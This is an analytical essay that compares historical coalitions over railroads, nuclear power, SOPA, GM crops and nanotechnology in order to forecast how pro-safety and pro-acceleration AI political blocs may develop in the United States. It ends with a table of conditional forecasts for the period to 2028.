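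Other issues have moved in and out of party conflict. American politicians divided over nuclear power in the 1970s, yet the Senate voted almost unanimously for faster licensing in 2024. Most German parties agreed on the nuclear phase-out in 2011 but now split over it along left-right lines. French parties made nuclear power part of their old argument about state ownership early on, so they hardly debated whether to have reactors. Bills against harmful online material, by contrast, have had cross-party support for decades, with lopsided Senate votes in 1996, 2018 and 2024.

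A new issue seems most likely to become partisan when it resembles an old partisan issue. Railroad regulation looked to its opponents like the fight over silver, and net neutrality looked like any other dispute about regulating business. Protecting children appeals to both parties, so legislators have little reason to vote along party lines.

### Which coalitions last

The alliance against SOPA divided after its victory, whereas the German opponents of nuclear power kept going for almost fifty years. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) uses the term *event coalition* for groups that join forces around a single protest. It compares successful and failed attempts to build alliances for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. The groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem. They also had to expect a benefit from pooling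 resources, and to convince each other that they would keep their promises and settle their disputes. The SOPA blackout required much less of this, because each website could shut itself down for a day. That may be one reason the alliance did not last.

Local grievances and organisations did not always keep a movement alive. The Populists had both but lost their independence within four years of founding their party. In France, reactors kept opening, so people nearby still had a grievance. Yet by the end of the 1980s, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak, German activists dominated the few protests at the French plants of Fessenheim and Cattenom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, by contrast, has survived since 1990 without any local grievance.

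Unlike the French movement, the German movement had an early victory when it stopped the reactor at Wyhl. Its supporters could then believe that protest worked, whereas many French people came to accept reactors they could not stop. Organisations therefore probably last longer when they can win something between crises, in a court, a state government or a parliament.

### When business is divided

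Merchants and oil refiners gave the campaign for railroad regulation money and a commercial argument, and Google's opposition to SOPA gave the blackout much of its reach. After the internet companies switched to supporting the sex-trafficking bill in 2017, Congress passed it almost unanimously. Congress had not enacted the Kids Online Safety Act by mid-November 2026, even though Microsoft, Apple, X and Snap support it.

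Nuclear power fits this pattern worst. German utilities were united and had a lot at stake. Charlie Harrison estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that the 2010 decision to extend the reactors' lives would have brought them about €73 billion in extra profit. The Bundestag reversed that decision within a year, and some of the companies sued for billions. American utilities were united too, and slow demand hurt them more than any rival industry did. The Populists had a business ally in the silver mines in 1896, but Bryan still lost.

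Railroad laws and SOPA may have divided businesses because they determined who would carry which duties, so a burden on one company gave another an advantage. The nuclear disputes were often about whether the industry should exist, and its members had little reason to disagree about that. Political institutions also affect how much a split matters. *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* points out that members of a congressional committee can block other people's proposals, so a business interest with allies on the relevant committee may win even when it is outnumbered.

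### Electoral rules

This pattern fits more cases than the other five. Proportional representation gave the German Greens seats in 1983, but French environmentalists won a larger share of the vote ten years later and got no seats. The American system pushed the Populists into an alliance with the Democrats. American opponents of nuclear power never built a significant party, and by 1980 the Democratic platform had taken up much of their cause.

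The exceptions suggest that electoral rules help a party survive but do not create one. The Pirates won seats in four German state parliaments and then collapsed under the same rules that had helped the Greens survive. Most of western Europe has some form of proportional representation, but nobody there founded a successful party to oppose robots. In Sweden, the Centre Party took up the anti-nuclear cause even though a new party could have won seats. American rules do not prevent a new party from winning votes either, since the Populists won half the vote in Kansas in 1892.

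A movement needs more than a party to represent it. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter on western Europe, uses data on public opinion, protests and Green parties to argue that hostile opinion and large protests do not change nuclear policy unless the established parties also change their positions.

### What accidents do

Chernobyl is the best test of whether accidents create coalitions, because the same accident reached several countries at once. In West Germany it came during the campaign against the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant. The federal government said there was no acute danger, while state and local authorities closed playgrounds and swimming pools. The Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia then refused to license a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar.

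The Dutch anti-nuclear movement had largely broken up after a failed campaign in 1981. When the Chernobyl accident happened, the Netherlands was about to choose sites for two new reactors, and an election was close. The government quickly postponed the decision, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. So the accident affected Dutch policy but did not revive the movement. In Switzerland, where a planned plant at Kaiseraugst was already controversial, protesters held some large demonstrations until the government postponed that project too.

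In the United States, organised protest also came before the major accident. Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, credits the Clamshell Alliance with starting the protest movement, and the Alliance formed in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island. Protest rose sharply after the accident around Harrisburg, close to the damaged reactor, but some people there had already organised. Italy is the strongest counterexample, because Chernobyl turned a public that had favoured nuclear power firmly against it.

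*What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, by the sociologist Doug McAdam, describes a 1982 experiment that helps to explain why outrage so often needs an existing group to turn it into resistance. Researchers advertised for paid volunteers and formed them into 33 groups to discuss an oil company's attempt to take a petrol station away from its owner. The volunteers learned that the firm running the sessions worked for the oil company. The person in charge then pressed them harder and harder to make statements on video in the company's favour. By the end it was obvious that the firm was using them, yet slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

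McAdam attributes much of the volunteers' difficulty to their lack of a shared identity beforehand. The ministers who led the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 had congregations they could call on. A young man who never got hired at a car plant is more like one of the volunteers.

Shocks do not always help even a well-organised movement. Internet campaigners had defeated the SOPA copyright bill a year before Snowden's revelations of 2013, yet Congress limited only one surveillance programme afterwards.

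### Rival concerns

Climate change probably made it easier for people to support nuclear power again, and rising energy prices later gave them a reason to. Climate change is the usual explanation, but it had been a major political subject for years by 2016, when a majority of Americans still opposed nuclear power.

The war in Ukraine delayed the closure of Germany's last reactors by only one winter, although most Germans by then thought it wrong to close them. A country's own energy supplies also explain little about attitudes to nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak note that Britain and the Netherlands both had large energy resources, yet the Dutch were far more hostile to nuclear power.

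Rival concerns can weaken any coalition, including one in favour of regulation. In 1884, southern Democrats were ready to abandon their railroad bill over an amendment requiring equal treatment for Black passengers, until northern Democrats helped them weaken the amendment. Civil War pensions probably kept some northern farmers away from the Populists. Child safety did the most damage to the internet alliance, because the companies could afford to comply with a law on that subject, while the civil libertarians could not accept any such law.

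### How much seven cases can prove

Six of the seven cases are well known because people fought over them. Suppose that 100 new technologies each seriously harm some group, and that coalitions form against ten of them. A historian who studies only those ten will find serious harm every time and may conclude that harm produces coalitions, although the other 90 harmful technologies produced none. Social scientists call this *selecting on the dependent variable*, or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain.

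McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this problem. They picked 20 American communities where developers had proposed large energy projects and federal rules required a formal environmental review, whether or not anyone had protested. Only one of the 20 produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived. That community had 24 of the 28 protests the researchers counted. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, their 2012 book on the study, concludes that research on movements has exaggerated how common and how influential they are.

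The seven cases also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Three of them, the United States, Germany and France, involve nuclear power and the same accidents. The European movements were also connected. French protesters joined the occupation at Wyhl in Germany, and opponents across Europe wore the same badge, with a laughing sun and the slogan "Nuclear Energy? No, Thanks!" The argument that reactors would lead to a police state began in France, where it persuaded few people, and became a major theme in Germany. The railroad and Populist cases overlap too, because the Populists took over part of the railroad dispute. The seven cases therefore cover only four technologies, one of which had no coalition against it.

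Several causes are also disputed. If slow demand stopped most American reactors, we can learn little from their cancellation about how movements win. Britain's anti-nuclear movement was weak, but the country still built less than half of the nuclear share it had planned in 1974 because the industry had problems of its own. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on Britain, found only partial support for Baumgartner and Jones's account of how an industry loses control of policy. For the Interstate Commerce Act, Gilligan and colleagues consider the public-interest and private-interest explanations complementary, while Poole and Rosenthal put more weight on lasting political divisions.

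Harrison, who has taken part in several protests against AI development, estimates that protest raised the chance of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the chance of Europe's halt on new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50. Harrison changed the definition after a reader pointed out that the first version in effect assumed protest made each outcome certain. The ranges are best read as informed guesses, since they rest on a few hours' reading per case.

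### Technologies that stayed quiet

A better test would include technologies that might have caused a political fight and did not. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, is a good candidate. Jaspers (2012), in *Not Another GMO*, explains why many people expected it to be Europe's next GM controversy. The science was uncertain, and some nanotubes shared properties with asbestos. Nanotechnology's promoters included chemical and drug companies that campaigners already distrusted. Popular writers had imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they consumed everything on earth.

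In 2003 participants at a meeting in the European Parliament called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, and Greenpeace published a report on its risks. Yet hardly any campaign followed, and years later fewer than half of Europeans knew what nanotechnology was. Lorenzet, in *Fear of being irrelevant?*, calls it an "internal" controversy, conducted mostly among professionals.

Jaspers attributes the calm largely to early action by the European Commission. The Commission had become the world's largest funder of nanotechnology research, so it had a lot to lose from a repeat of the GM dispute. It paid for safety research, held talks with campaign groups and extended existing laws step by step. Makers of cosmetics and food packaging also wanted clear rules because they feared losing customers' trust.

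Jaspers admits that it is hard to prove that officials had learned from the GM dispute. His own evidence also supports the simpler explanation that campaign groups were busy with GM crops and a huge new law on chemicals, and had few people to spare for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology also didn't threaten a particular town or trade, as reactors and railroads did.

By Harrison's figures, the United States grows GM crops on more than 70 million hectares and Europe on about 0.1 million. European campaigners had been organising since the 1980s, so they were ready when the crops made headlines in 1997 and 1998, although nobody had shown that the crops had hurt anyone. This fits the evidence from the nuclear case that a movement has to exist before an event can help it. It also shows that a movement can grow without an accident.

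People have sometimes chosen not to develop technologies they could have profited from. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which the reason was harm to other people. These cases are easy to miss because people tend to assume that a technology nobody built was never practical. Harrison gives small campaigns some of the credit for stopping SCoPEx, a planned experiment in reflecting sunlight away from the earth. The experiment had no established industry behind it, unlike nuclear power or GM crops.

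Collections of famous fights and collections of restrained technologies both select cases by how they ended, which biases them in opposite directions. McAdam and Boudet's method would avoid both biases. A researcher could list every technology for which a government ordered a formal risk review in a given period, and only then find out which ones led to protests, parties or laws. The list would probably include nanotechnology and nuclear power, but might well leave out industrial robots, whose main harm was to jobs.

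## What the past cases predict for pro-safety and pro-acceleration blocs

Neither side in American AI politics is a bloc yet. Both have organisations and money, but a bloc has to last through several national elections, and only one has tested them. Supporters of binding limits on advanced AI have no local base like the one that kept the German anti-nuclear movement going between crises, and supporters of faster AI development never had the public goodwill that protected the nuclear industry in its early years.

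### The safety coalition's donors and voters

Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who contributed nothing, so by Olson's logic we should expect few people to fund it. Campaigners for reactor safety and an open internet had the same problem. The AI safety coalition has got around it by raising money from a few rich donors and from employees of AI companies, who understand the subject and can afford to give.

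The pro-safety bloc looks more like the alliance against SOPA than like the winegrowers of Wyhl, in that campaigners supply most of the arguments and a company supplies much of the money. The internet companies left their allies when Congress offered them a law they could afford to obey. Anthropic, which helps to finance the Public First network, could face a similar choice. A large developer can bear the cost of outside testing and a compulsory wait. If Congress enacted Amodei's plan, Anthropic would have most of what it has asked for, but advocates of a general pause would not.

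Some of these partners are already quarrelling. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected reactions to Anthropic's filing in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the company was warning of catastrophe while planning a sale that would speed up the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, was glad that Amodei had proposed a slowdown but thought Anthropic should go first. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop even if others carried on. New shareholders may also ask why the company pays for a campaign to restrict its own products. But the sale would probably make many Anthropic employees richer, and some of them give to safety groups.

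Voters could make the coalition less dependent on such donors, but few vote on AI yet. Hashim and his co-authors cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, answers that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". The article gives the examples of gun safety and abortion, which most voters have never ranked among their top five issues.

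In a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5 per cent is 1,500 people. If a third of them switched parties over AI, those 500 votes would move the margin by 1,000, or a third of a percentage point, which would decide only the very closest races. This estimate assumes that all 1,500 want the same thing, but a voter who names data centres may be thinking about electricity bills.

### Who has the sites and the members

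Many Americans fear an AI catastrophe, but few vote on it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent of Trump's 2024 voters, and the same share of Harris's, thought it almost certain. No town faces this danger more than another, so people worried about it have no obvious place to organise. Three groups that oppose parts of the AI industry have quite different resources for organising.

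| | People worried about catastrophe | Opponents of data centres | People worried about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to organise | None in particular | Some 1,500 planned sites | Workplaces and universities |
| Organisations | Super PACs, research institutes, networks of AI company staff | More than 800 groups in 49 states | Unions, most of them busy with other issues |
| Active supporters | Few, but well informed | Many, from both parties | Potentially the most, but few have organised around AI |
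| Money | Tens of millions of dollars from a small number of donors | Little | Union funds |
| What would satisfy them | Binding tests or a slowdown | Cancelling or improving the local project | Secure jobs or compensation |

The opponents of data centres most resemble the movements that lasted. The table's counts of groups and sites come from Spotlight PA (2026). In Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026), a veteran of the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline says its coalitions took years to build, whereas opposition to data centres has grown faster and spread more widely. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an Annenberg survey in which opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent, with 69 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans opposed.

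Like the occupiers of Wyhl, these groups have won some early victories. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* says that more than a hundred communities have adopted moratoriums. The article compares the campaigners unfavourably with the Clamshell Alliance, which failed to stop the Seabrook reactor, now the source of nearly 8 per cent of New England's electricity. But it overlooks how much longer the Alliance had to fight. Seabrook's first reactor opened 14 years after the Alliance formed, so its opponents had many hearings to attend, while a company can build a data centre in about two years. Opponents of data centres therefore have to win early, and once a building is running many of them may accept it, as people near French reactors did.

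Spotlight PA describes the backlash against data centers as a series of separate fights, which may be in a "pre-partisan phase" before the parties absorb them. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes them as the outline of a nonpartisan working-class coalition, with conservative farmers in Michigan on the same side as suburban homeowners in Missouri. These groups do have the same opponents, but each town can win by pushing the data center into the next county, which doesn't help the coalition.

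At Wyhl, farmers and students came together because both thought officials had made the decision without them. A similar complaint, that a handful of companies is deciding everyone's future, could unite data-centre groups with people who fear a catastrophe. One campaign in Montana tried something like this in 2026 with an advertisement in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction. The two causes could also help each other by accident. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Moratoriums on that scale would slow AI down even if residents supported them for other reasons.

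A broad alliance would divert effort from AI safety. Leicht warned in September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". The German Greens lasted partly because they campaigned on missiles and feminism as well as nuclear reactors. A safety movement that broadened in the same way would spend much of its time on water and electricity prices, and lower power bills might satisfy its members. Opposition to data centres is therefore likely to last as a local movement, but it is not a pro-safety bloc and may never become one.

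### The acceleration coalition

The early nuclear industry had a promoter in the executive branch, a friendly committee in Congress and a public that mostly did not fear it. The pro-acceleration side has only the promoter in the executive branch. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban it wanted on state AI laws. Baumgartner and Jones thought that an industry loses control of policy when its public image turns bad, but the AI companies had a bad image before they had control.

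The coalition's hold on the executive branch is also less secure than it looks. Saunders argues that Trump's AI policy is shaped through donors, company executives and David Sacks, which keeps it coherent as long as the donors agree with each other and the White House listens to them. The nuclear industry, by contrast, had a law, an agency and a congressional committee behind it, all of which would survive a change of president. Saunders expects the AI arrangement to break down as its members' interests diverge.

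The pro-acceleration bloc also gets its money from a small number of people. Concentrated interests organise easily, as Olson said, but a donor can also leave easily. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that Building the Future, its new super PAC for promoting data centres, reported none either. After the election, Leading the Future promised a "multi-cycle effort", according to Gage. The companies that build and supply data centres may be more dependable, because they have contracts and land at stake. Their trade body, the Data Center Coalition, represents roughly 50 companies and told Axios that it was "catching up" with its opponents.

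Construction unions have the same reason to support data centres as they had to support reactors. A finished data centre employs few people, though, so this support depends on companies continuing to build. The French union CGT, by contrast, defended nuclear power for decades because thousands of its members had permanent jobs at the state utility.

Railroad boosters could appeal to farmers in towns without a railroad, who paid more to ship their crops. Data-centre developers lack a comparable argument because people can use the same chatbot whether or not their town has a data centre. A data centre does bring tax revenue and some construction work, which matter to some places.

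More than a billion people use AI, and most of them presumably benefit, but they are not organised. Internet users weren't either until Wikipedia went dark for a day in 2012, and they acted then because a bill threatened something they used. Rules like those in Amodei's plan would not take away anything users would notice. The acceleration side would have its best chance of mobilising them if a law made a popular service worse or more expensive.

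Rivalry with China lets the pro-acceleration coalition appeal to something larger than profit. When the leading developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump denounced a conspiracy against AI and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a data centre complex on 40,000 acres in Utah, claimed that Chinese money was behind the protests there, according to City Journal. The argument may persuade Republicans who already support Trump. But rivalry with China is also a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, which many safety advocates want.

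### Forecasts from the railroads and from party history

Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, raises the possibility that AI will change the country, including its politics, as much as the railroads did. Thompson interviewed the historian Richard White, who argues that the transcontinental railroads created modern lobbying and made the whole economy unstable. The federal government guaranteed the companies' bonds and gave them land, and they then borrowed against their equipment, track, land and even future profits. Investors were so wary that a company might have to promise to repay $100 million to raise $75 million. Crashes followed in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s.

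Thompson points out that private companies are paying for the AI boom, and that most of them used their own cash until the autumn of 2025. But Bank of America had just reported that borrowing for AI data centres "exploded" in September and October.

The railroad comparison is more useful for predicting public anger than for predicting how either bloc will fare. The Populists organised when crop prices were falling and farmers' debts were not falling with them. A crash in AI investment could likewise turn people who have never thought about AI safety against the AI companies, and they would probably demand relief for themselves or punishment for the companies before they demanded tests on models. A crash would also shrink the fortunes that fund both sides' super PACs.

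The historian Jennifer Burns, writing for the Niskanen Center, notes that American reform of industrial capitalism took about sixty years, from the completion of the transcontinental railroad in 1869 to the New Deal of the 1930s. Tariffs had long divided farmers from factory towns, and only repeated crises brought them together. Burns thinks the response to digital technology may come faster because everything else now moves faster. The election of 1896 supports her account of slow reform, since farmers and city workers were still divided almost thirty years after the railroad was completed. The evidence that politics has sped up is mixed. Opposition to data centres grew quickly, but Congress has been debating children's online safety since 2022 without passing a law.

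Saunders makes the most explicit forecast about parties. He pictures a chart with economic views on one axis and social views on the other, and a line separating Democrats from Republicans. In 1960 the line divided people mainly by economics. By 2024 it had turned about ninety degrees and divided educated social liberals from socially conservative populists. In May 2026 he drew a second line for AI that crosses the first, with supporters and critics of the technology in both parties.

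He drew the new line only for politicians, donors and activists, and expects voters to follow more slowly. Political scientists disagree about how voters follow. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that on race, party leaders moved first after 1964 and voters followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that voters already had consistent views and moved to the party that matched those views once the leaders' positions became clear. If Carmines and Stimson are right, the parties' nominees in 2028 could largely decide which party is the sceptical one. If Saunders is right, voters' older beliefs about business and regulation will limit how far the nominees can go.

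Saunders's chart fits some of the main actors poorly. He put Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, yet Bores was Leading the Future's first target, and he concluded that Anthropic fits none of the four quadrants. Both cases suggest that whether someone likes AI and whether they want rules for it are separate questions. Saunders called his predictions "worth tracking, probably not worth betting on".

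Leicht predicted in the subtitle of an April 2026 essay that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Poole and Rosenthal found much the same about railroads. The parties in Congress are already further apart on data centres than on safety or jobs, which suggests that data centres will become a partisan issue first.

### Forecasts about jobs and wealth

In *AI & Jobs* (August 2025), Leicht predicted that Democrats would campaign against AI over jobs while Republicans defended it. Democrats already criticise large corporations, and Republicans would struggle to campaign against an industry that grew while they were in power and whose executives they had welcomed to the White House. Leicht also expected AI to affect office workers more than manual workers and junior staff more than senior staff. Those most affected would be mostly young people in cities, who tend to vote Democratic. Republicans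 could answer that AI was creating construction jobs in their states.

Democrats moved against the industry mostly over data centres. In *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) wrote in September that, with that partial exception, the party had done little to turn public anger about technology into a platform. The Republican answer has fared worse. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) was already reporting revolts against data centres in Indiana and Ohio, where the construction jobs would be.

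Leicht's warning to safety advocates has held up better. He thought it was a mistake to count on job losses to create support for strong AI regulation, because parties can respond to job losses in many other ways. For example, the parties that won the votes of workers hurt by industrial robots offered border controls and tariffs. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht argued that even a small rise in unemployment could upend national politics if AI agents began to replace junior office workers.

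In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels expects the 2028 argument to be about who owns the profits. Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax on the leading AI companies, payable in shares, that would put half their stock in a public fund. Sam Altman accepts the principle but suggests 2.5 per cent. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, supports a public fund without direct government ownership, and Trump said there was "something very interesting" about the idea.

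In France, state ownership kept the Communists and the CGT on the side of nuclear power. Public ownership might have a similar effect on the politics of AI. If every American household received a dividend from AI companies, some critics on the left would gain a reason to want those companies to grow, and the acceleration side would have the large base of supporters with a financial stake that it now lacks. People who fear a catastrophe would still fear it but would have fewer allies.

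### Leung's model of states, companies and researchers

Jade Leung made her forecast in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), before most of these groups existed. She studied how the United States developed aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography, and found a common sequence. Researchers make the early discoveries, often with government money. Companies then take over, and the government becomes one of their customers. Finally, a foreign rival or public alarm gives the government a reason to take back some control.

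Leung predicted that the government would restrict exports of AI, that some companies would work with the military while others refused, and that researchers would lose influence. The first prediction was right. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Leung expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had on cryptography, but chips are easier to stop at a border than software.

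The second prediction also looks correct. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and Anduril, a defence company, began working on the same project. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, while OpenAI, according to Saunders, dealt with the administration case by case.

The prediction about researchers is harder to judge. Employees signed the July letter in large numbers and helped to stop Greg Brockman's second donation. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom said the reason was their concern for safety. Researchers are powerful mainly because companies need them. Anthropic estimates that AI now leads more than a quarter of its research and development, so that power may shrink for a reason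 Leung did not foresee. The safety coalition relies on researchers for knowledge as well as money, and would be wise to organise them while they are hard to replace.

The model has only three actors, and Leung acknowledged that it might need others, such as civil society. It does not cover town meetings or super PACs, so it cannot directly predict either bloc. It does suggest that security officials will matter more. In October 2026 the White House put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on the risks of AI and began to set up incident reporting. If officials like these come to want controls, they could impose some without a popular movement.

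### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI is changing faster than the politics around it. Irwin and colleagues describe an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. House members took about ten years to settle into a stable pattern of votes on railroads, but railroads posed much the same problem in 1886 as in 1874. AI may pose a different problem by the time Congress settles into a pattern of votes on the current one. This is the best reason to distrust forecasts from history, including forecasts that AI will split the parties in a particular way.

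Widespread use of a technology makes a ban unlikely, and users can defend a service they like, as they did against SOPA. But widespread use does not protect companies from safety rules, since people who use a product every day usually want it to be safe. Farmers used railroads every season and still wanted to regulate them.

Companies have asked for regulation before. The railroads could tolerate commissions like the one in Illinois, and Meta eventually supported a child-safety bill. The leading AI companies are unusual in saying their own product could be catastrophic. The nuclear industry spent the 1970s denying that its own could be, and its critics had to persuade the public. In the polls that Hashim, Irwin and Ford cite, 60 per cent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. The warnings help the safety coalition now, but the companies can also use them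 to ask for rules that suit their interests.

Harm to professional workers could change political coalitions the most. Junior lawyers and programmers have professional associations, know how to write to a newspaper, and vote more than the young men whom car plants never hired, who had no union and often stopped voting. Gardels quotes Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, who says that manual workers and young office workers now sound the same, and calls them "a new coalition". That alliance would be much broader than the one against data centres. But it depends on job losses that people can see and blame on AI, and new technology also makes many professionals better off. Those who keep their jobs may, like Gallego's "ordinary winners", support whoever is in power.

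### Conditional forecasts to 2028

The likelihoods in the table are the author's rough judgement. They apply only if the condition in the first column holds.

| If | Then | Likelihood (author's judgement) | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI accident causes a national emergency | The US will have no federal law requiring outside tests of the most advanced models by the end of 2027 | 55% | Trump signs one, or Congress overrides his veto |
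| Such a law does pass | The safety donors and the AI populists will back rival bills or candidates in 2028 | 70% | Public First and Guardrails Alliance support the same main bill and never oppose each other's candidates |
| The House votes on a national moratorium on data centres | At least four in five Republicans will vote against it | 85% | More than a fifth vote in favour |
| Unemployment among recent graduates rises by two percentage points or more | The Democratic nominee will promise more about jobs or shared wealth than about catastrophic risk | 80% | The nominee's main promise on AI is a limit on advanced models |
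| An AI accident kills many Americans or shuts down essential services | Congress will pass binding safety rules within a year | 65% | A year passes with only hearings or voluntary commitments |
| Investment in AI does not crash | Pro-acceleration super PACs will spend more on candidates in 2028 than the $27.9 million of 2026 | 75% | They spend less |
| There is neither an emergency nor a jump in unemployment | The Democratic platform of 2028 will promise mandatory tests of advanced models and the Republican platform will not | 60% | Both platforms promise them, or neither does |

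The first forecast is less optimistic than Hashim, who expects a law in the first months of 2027. Hashim's reasons are good. The industry's super PACs lost, so legislators have less to fear from them, and the companies want to be on good terms with a possible Democratic president. But the Kids Online Safety Act has not yet passed despite broad support, and Democrats have not agreed on an AI bill. One party insider told Irwin, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

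The accident forecast assumes the safety groups still have their staff and money. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had the largest effect where opponents had organised beforehand, and American safety groups already have draft bills and allies in Congress. The forecast's likelihood is not higher because both sides could also argue over the accident, and Trump might blame a foreign government.

The forecast about party platforms could also easily be wrong. Most voters in both parties want AI under human control, and a Republican could take up the cause to win votes. An observer interviewed by GZERO Media would watch for a politician who makes AI a personal issue, as Trump did with trade. If such a politician wins the Republican nomination in 2028, the parties could switch sides on AI, as they did on railroads between 1874 and 1886.
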